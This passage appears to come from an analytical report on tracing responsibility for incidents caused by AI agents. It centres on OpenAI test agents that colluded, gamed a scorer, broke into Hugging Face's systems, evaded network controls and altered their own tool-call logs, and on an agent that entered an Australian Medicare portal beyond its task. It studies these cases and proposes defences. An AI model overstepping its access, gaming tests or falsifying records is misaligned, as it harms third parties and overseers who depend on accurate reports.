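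| 19 July | Receives an alert about activity inside its own systems | |
| 20 July | Links the intrusion to its agents | Confirms matching evidence |
| 21 July | Makes a public statement | |

On 16 July, Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 events and could tell that autonomous agents had carried them out, apparently with software built for security research. It did not know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one.

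Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Its own logs were not enough, so its staff matched them with some of the agents' logs, which they had recovered from a third party's machine that the agents had been using as a base.

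OpenAI had the instructions and transcripts, and knew which models it was testing. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company was unaware of the attack while it was happening. Even the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and nothing at the time suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

Three details linked OpenAI's agents to the incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found access credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. The name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had kept the files also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

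None of these details was meant to identify an agent. If the agents had left fewer files behind, the two companies might have taken much longer to find that they were investigating the same incident.

The combined records also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first statement gave the same motive. Investigators who later read the agents' reasoning concluded that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Better protection for the solutions would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

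### What METR found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts, mostly very long.

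OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness, and its instructions warned that any other approach would fail. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with these impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the scorer instead, and once they could communicate, they divided up the work.

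One agent did much of the organising. It joined about ten hours after the message board began, and the agent that had started the board shared its research with the new agent. While active, the new agent sent about 10% of all assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to this agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from 17% to 48%.

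This coordinator's assignments do not show that it caused almost a third of the attack. A transcript can show that an agent received an assignment, but not that the agent would have behaved differently without it. Most of the coordinator's assignments were about other ways of fooling the scorer. By 11 July, when the attack began to grow quickly, the coordinator was sending only about 5% of assignments, and other coordinators had become more active. The attack spread after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another reproduced the result and posted it. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in.

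### Which instruction caused the intrusion?

An investigator can start with OpenAI's instruction to any one of those 700 agents. The instruction is a but-for cause, since the agent would not have existed without a task. But it explains little, because OpenAI told the agent to do something else and ruled out the alternatives.

The next candidate is a request from another agent. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have interpreted such requests as instructions. But the sender had often adopted the goal from someone else's message and passed it on as its own. Some agents gave up their chance of completing their own tasks to run risky experiments for the group. By then they were pursuing a goal that was not in OpenAI's instructions to them.

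Training may also have contributed. OpenAI trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and the model showed both traits in the attack.

Finally, the agents chose to join the attack; the requests did not compel them. Their reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help other agents. A discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong quotes the case of an agent that judged another agent's activity malicious and refused to take part.

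The agents passed assignments to one another, as in a delegation chain, but OpenAI had never given the first agent permission to enter Hugging Face, so no later agent could have inherited it. Nobody authorised the intrusion, though its cause is harder to identify.

The but-for test fails here because the causes are redundant, as they were with the two forged messages. Suppose ten agents sent one agent the same request, and any one request would have been enough to recruit it. Each request has a degree of responsibility of only 1/10. If the ten senders had all copied the idea from one earlier message, that message could have a degree of 1, unless some other agent would have posted the idea anyway. The investigator would have to trace the idea through thousands of messages to find out.

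Nobody could test this by replaying the incident. OpenAI deactivated the internal model afterwards, and Wijk and colleagues had no access to it. Even with the model, they would have had to reconstruct the message board as it stood when each agent read it, and the responses from outside systems.

Conditions that all the agents shared are easier to assess. If OpenAI had prevented the agents from communicating, they could not have pooled their results. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. This supports blaming the open channel more than any single message, though an agent might still have attacked Hugging Face without the channel.

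### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. So the investigation cannot settle how far the model's training was to blame, which may be the most important part of the causal question.

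OpenAI could also remove non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from omissions marked in the text. They also say that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

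The evidence had gaps. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and some communication took place elsewhere. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made the record of a tool call differ from what ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful alteration would have been harder to spot. The earlier discussion of log integrity concerned operators who might falsify a record, whereas here the agents under investigation had altered the records.

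The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often uncritically accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. Wijk and colleagues found no sign of deliberate deception but could not rule it out. These problems are less likely to affect the counts of agents and messages than the account of the agents' motives.

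### A breach that the victim had not noticed

Hugging Face detected its intruder within days. In Australia, a government agency learned of an intrusion only because OpenAI told it.

On 23 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

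The agent had an ordinary research task. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, it was looking for public figures on per-person spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it could not get them the normal way, it found a route to internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports the date Albanese gave for the access, 18 June. Documents released in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put it between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in universal time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

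That was 83 days after the access and 29 days after the internal record. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The cause is far simpler to trace here than in the Hugging Face case, because one agent with one instruction reached the portal and OpenAI had the transcript. But the agency had no reason to investigate. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

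Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had since learned that it is better to give people partial information. The Hugging Face case supports this. Hugging Face published its disclosure before it had identified the model or the operator, so when OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials four days later, they could compare them with a known incident.

### How much control survives in each setting

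Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance for systems of agents: a single organisation, a federation of organisations that have agreed on common rules, and the open internet. The four approaches to attribution weaken from one tier to the next, though not all for the same reason:

| Approach | One organisation | Agreed federation | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify who authorised an action | The company can require a delegation token for every call | Members can agree to accept one another's tokens | Works only for agents that identify themselves |
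| Trace the data | The company can connect all its logs | Members can agree on formats and on when to release records | Usually stops at the company's own boundary |
| Rerun the task | The company can copy its own systems | Each member can rerun its part | The investigator has to simulate the outside systems |
| Name who answers | The company assigns the roles | Contracts can name contacts and divide losses | Depends on the law and on finding the operator |

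The invoice run is mostly in the middle tier. The company has contracts with its bank and its extraction service, so it can negotiate what they record. It has no contract with the forger, and may have none with a website the agent visits to check a supplier's address.

An agreement between organisations also has to cover how they will recognise each other's agents. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but that gave neither company a way to do this. After 20 July, the two began comparing evidence and working on the inquiry together, as members of a federation would. They had to arrange this after the damage was done, when some of the evidence was on other organisations' systems.

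An operator also cannot assume that its agents will stay in the tier it planned for. OpenAI built its test environment to keep the agents inside one organisation, but they reached the open internet. Even a company whose agent is meant only for internal use should therefore log every outgoing connection and provide a contact for outsiders who find the agent on their systems.

### Identifiers for agents

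One proposal would make agents easier to recognise across organisations. NIST's tenets already call for each agent to have an identity that leads back to whoever launched it. On the open internet, an operator could provide this as follows:

1. The operator generates a random code for each run and privately records the instruction, the model and the accountable owner that go with it.
2. Its network adds the code and a signature to every request that leaves the company.
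3. The website stores the code with its own log entry.
4. After an incident, the website sends the code to the operator, which can then find the run.

If the agent that entered the Medicare portal had carried such a code, the agency could have identified the responsible company as soon as it noticed the access. Noticing it would still have depended on OpenAI's or the portal's monitoring flagging the access as improper.

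The code would have been even less useful at Hugging Face. The agents there got around OpenAI's network controls and worked through other people's accounts and machines, so their requests would probably have arrived without it. A missing code would mean little while most internet traffic has none. Identifiers work best for agents that make mistakes while using their normal connections. They can't be the main protection against agents that evade controls or against criminals, who have no reason to identify themselves.

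Privacy is another objection, because if a person's agent used the same code at a pharmacy, a bank and a political website, those organisations could combine their logs to learn about the person. Using a different random code for each website would prevent this, but only the operator could then connect the entries. Investigators would again depend on the organisation with the most to lose from their findings. An independent body could hold the key that links the codes, but that body would become a target for theft and surveillance. The proposed verifiable actor chains offer a similar compromise by letting a company disclose only part of a chain to each recipient.

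### Sharing records after an incident

METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and have the most serious cases investigated more deeply, preferably by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies currently have wide discretion. OpenAI acknowledges that there is no established standard for what to disclose about unintended behaviour by AI systems, CTech reports.

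Australia plans to reduce that discretion. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government accepted the recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare case in November. AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cybersecurity incidents immediately, and a new regulator could evaluate models and impose penalties. The government intends to put these measures before parliament in 2027.

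A duty to report will achieve little if nobody acts on the reports. Services Australia has itself struggled with deadlines. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that 117 of 165 data breaches reached the privacy regulator 50 days or more after the agency learned of them. A company could also meet a strict deadline with reports too vague to use.

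Full transcripts would be more informative, but they may contain personal data, trade secrets, working passwords and instructions for an attack, so someone has to decide who may read which parts. Hugging Face analysed its logs with a model on its own computers, partly to keep credentials inside the company. Commercial models had also refused to process the attack material. In a comment on the METR investigation, a LessWrong reader criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and called for access like that of the US agency that investigates air accidents.

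The Hugging Face case suggests a way to limit the exposure. The three matching details were a few credentials, a server name and an account. Organisations could exchange such details first, with dates and times, and release transcripts only after a match, perhaps only to an independent investigator. They could compare hashes of the credentials instead, provided the credentials are too long to guess. A match identifies the agents but doesn't explain their behaviour, so the causal inquiry would still need the longer records.

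Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits on that inquiry in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, excluding their own time and the work of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. It has notified more than 100 organisations so far. Few companies that deploy agents could afford anything comparable, so a rule requiring full investigations of every incident would favour the largest operators or produce superficial reports.

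For the 48,000 euro payment, a narrower arrangement would be enough. The company's contract could require the extraction service to keep each document it receives, along with its reply and the software version used, for as long as someone might dispute the payment. After a loss, the service would release the record of that one call, so an investigator could check for a misreading and identify the software version that produced it.
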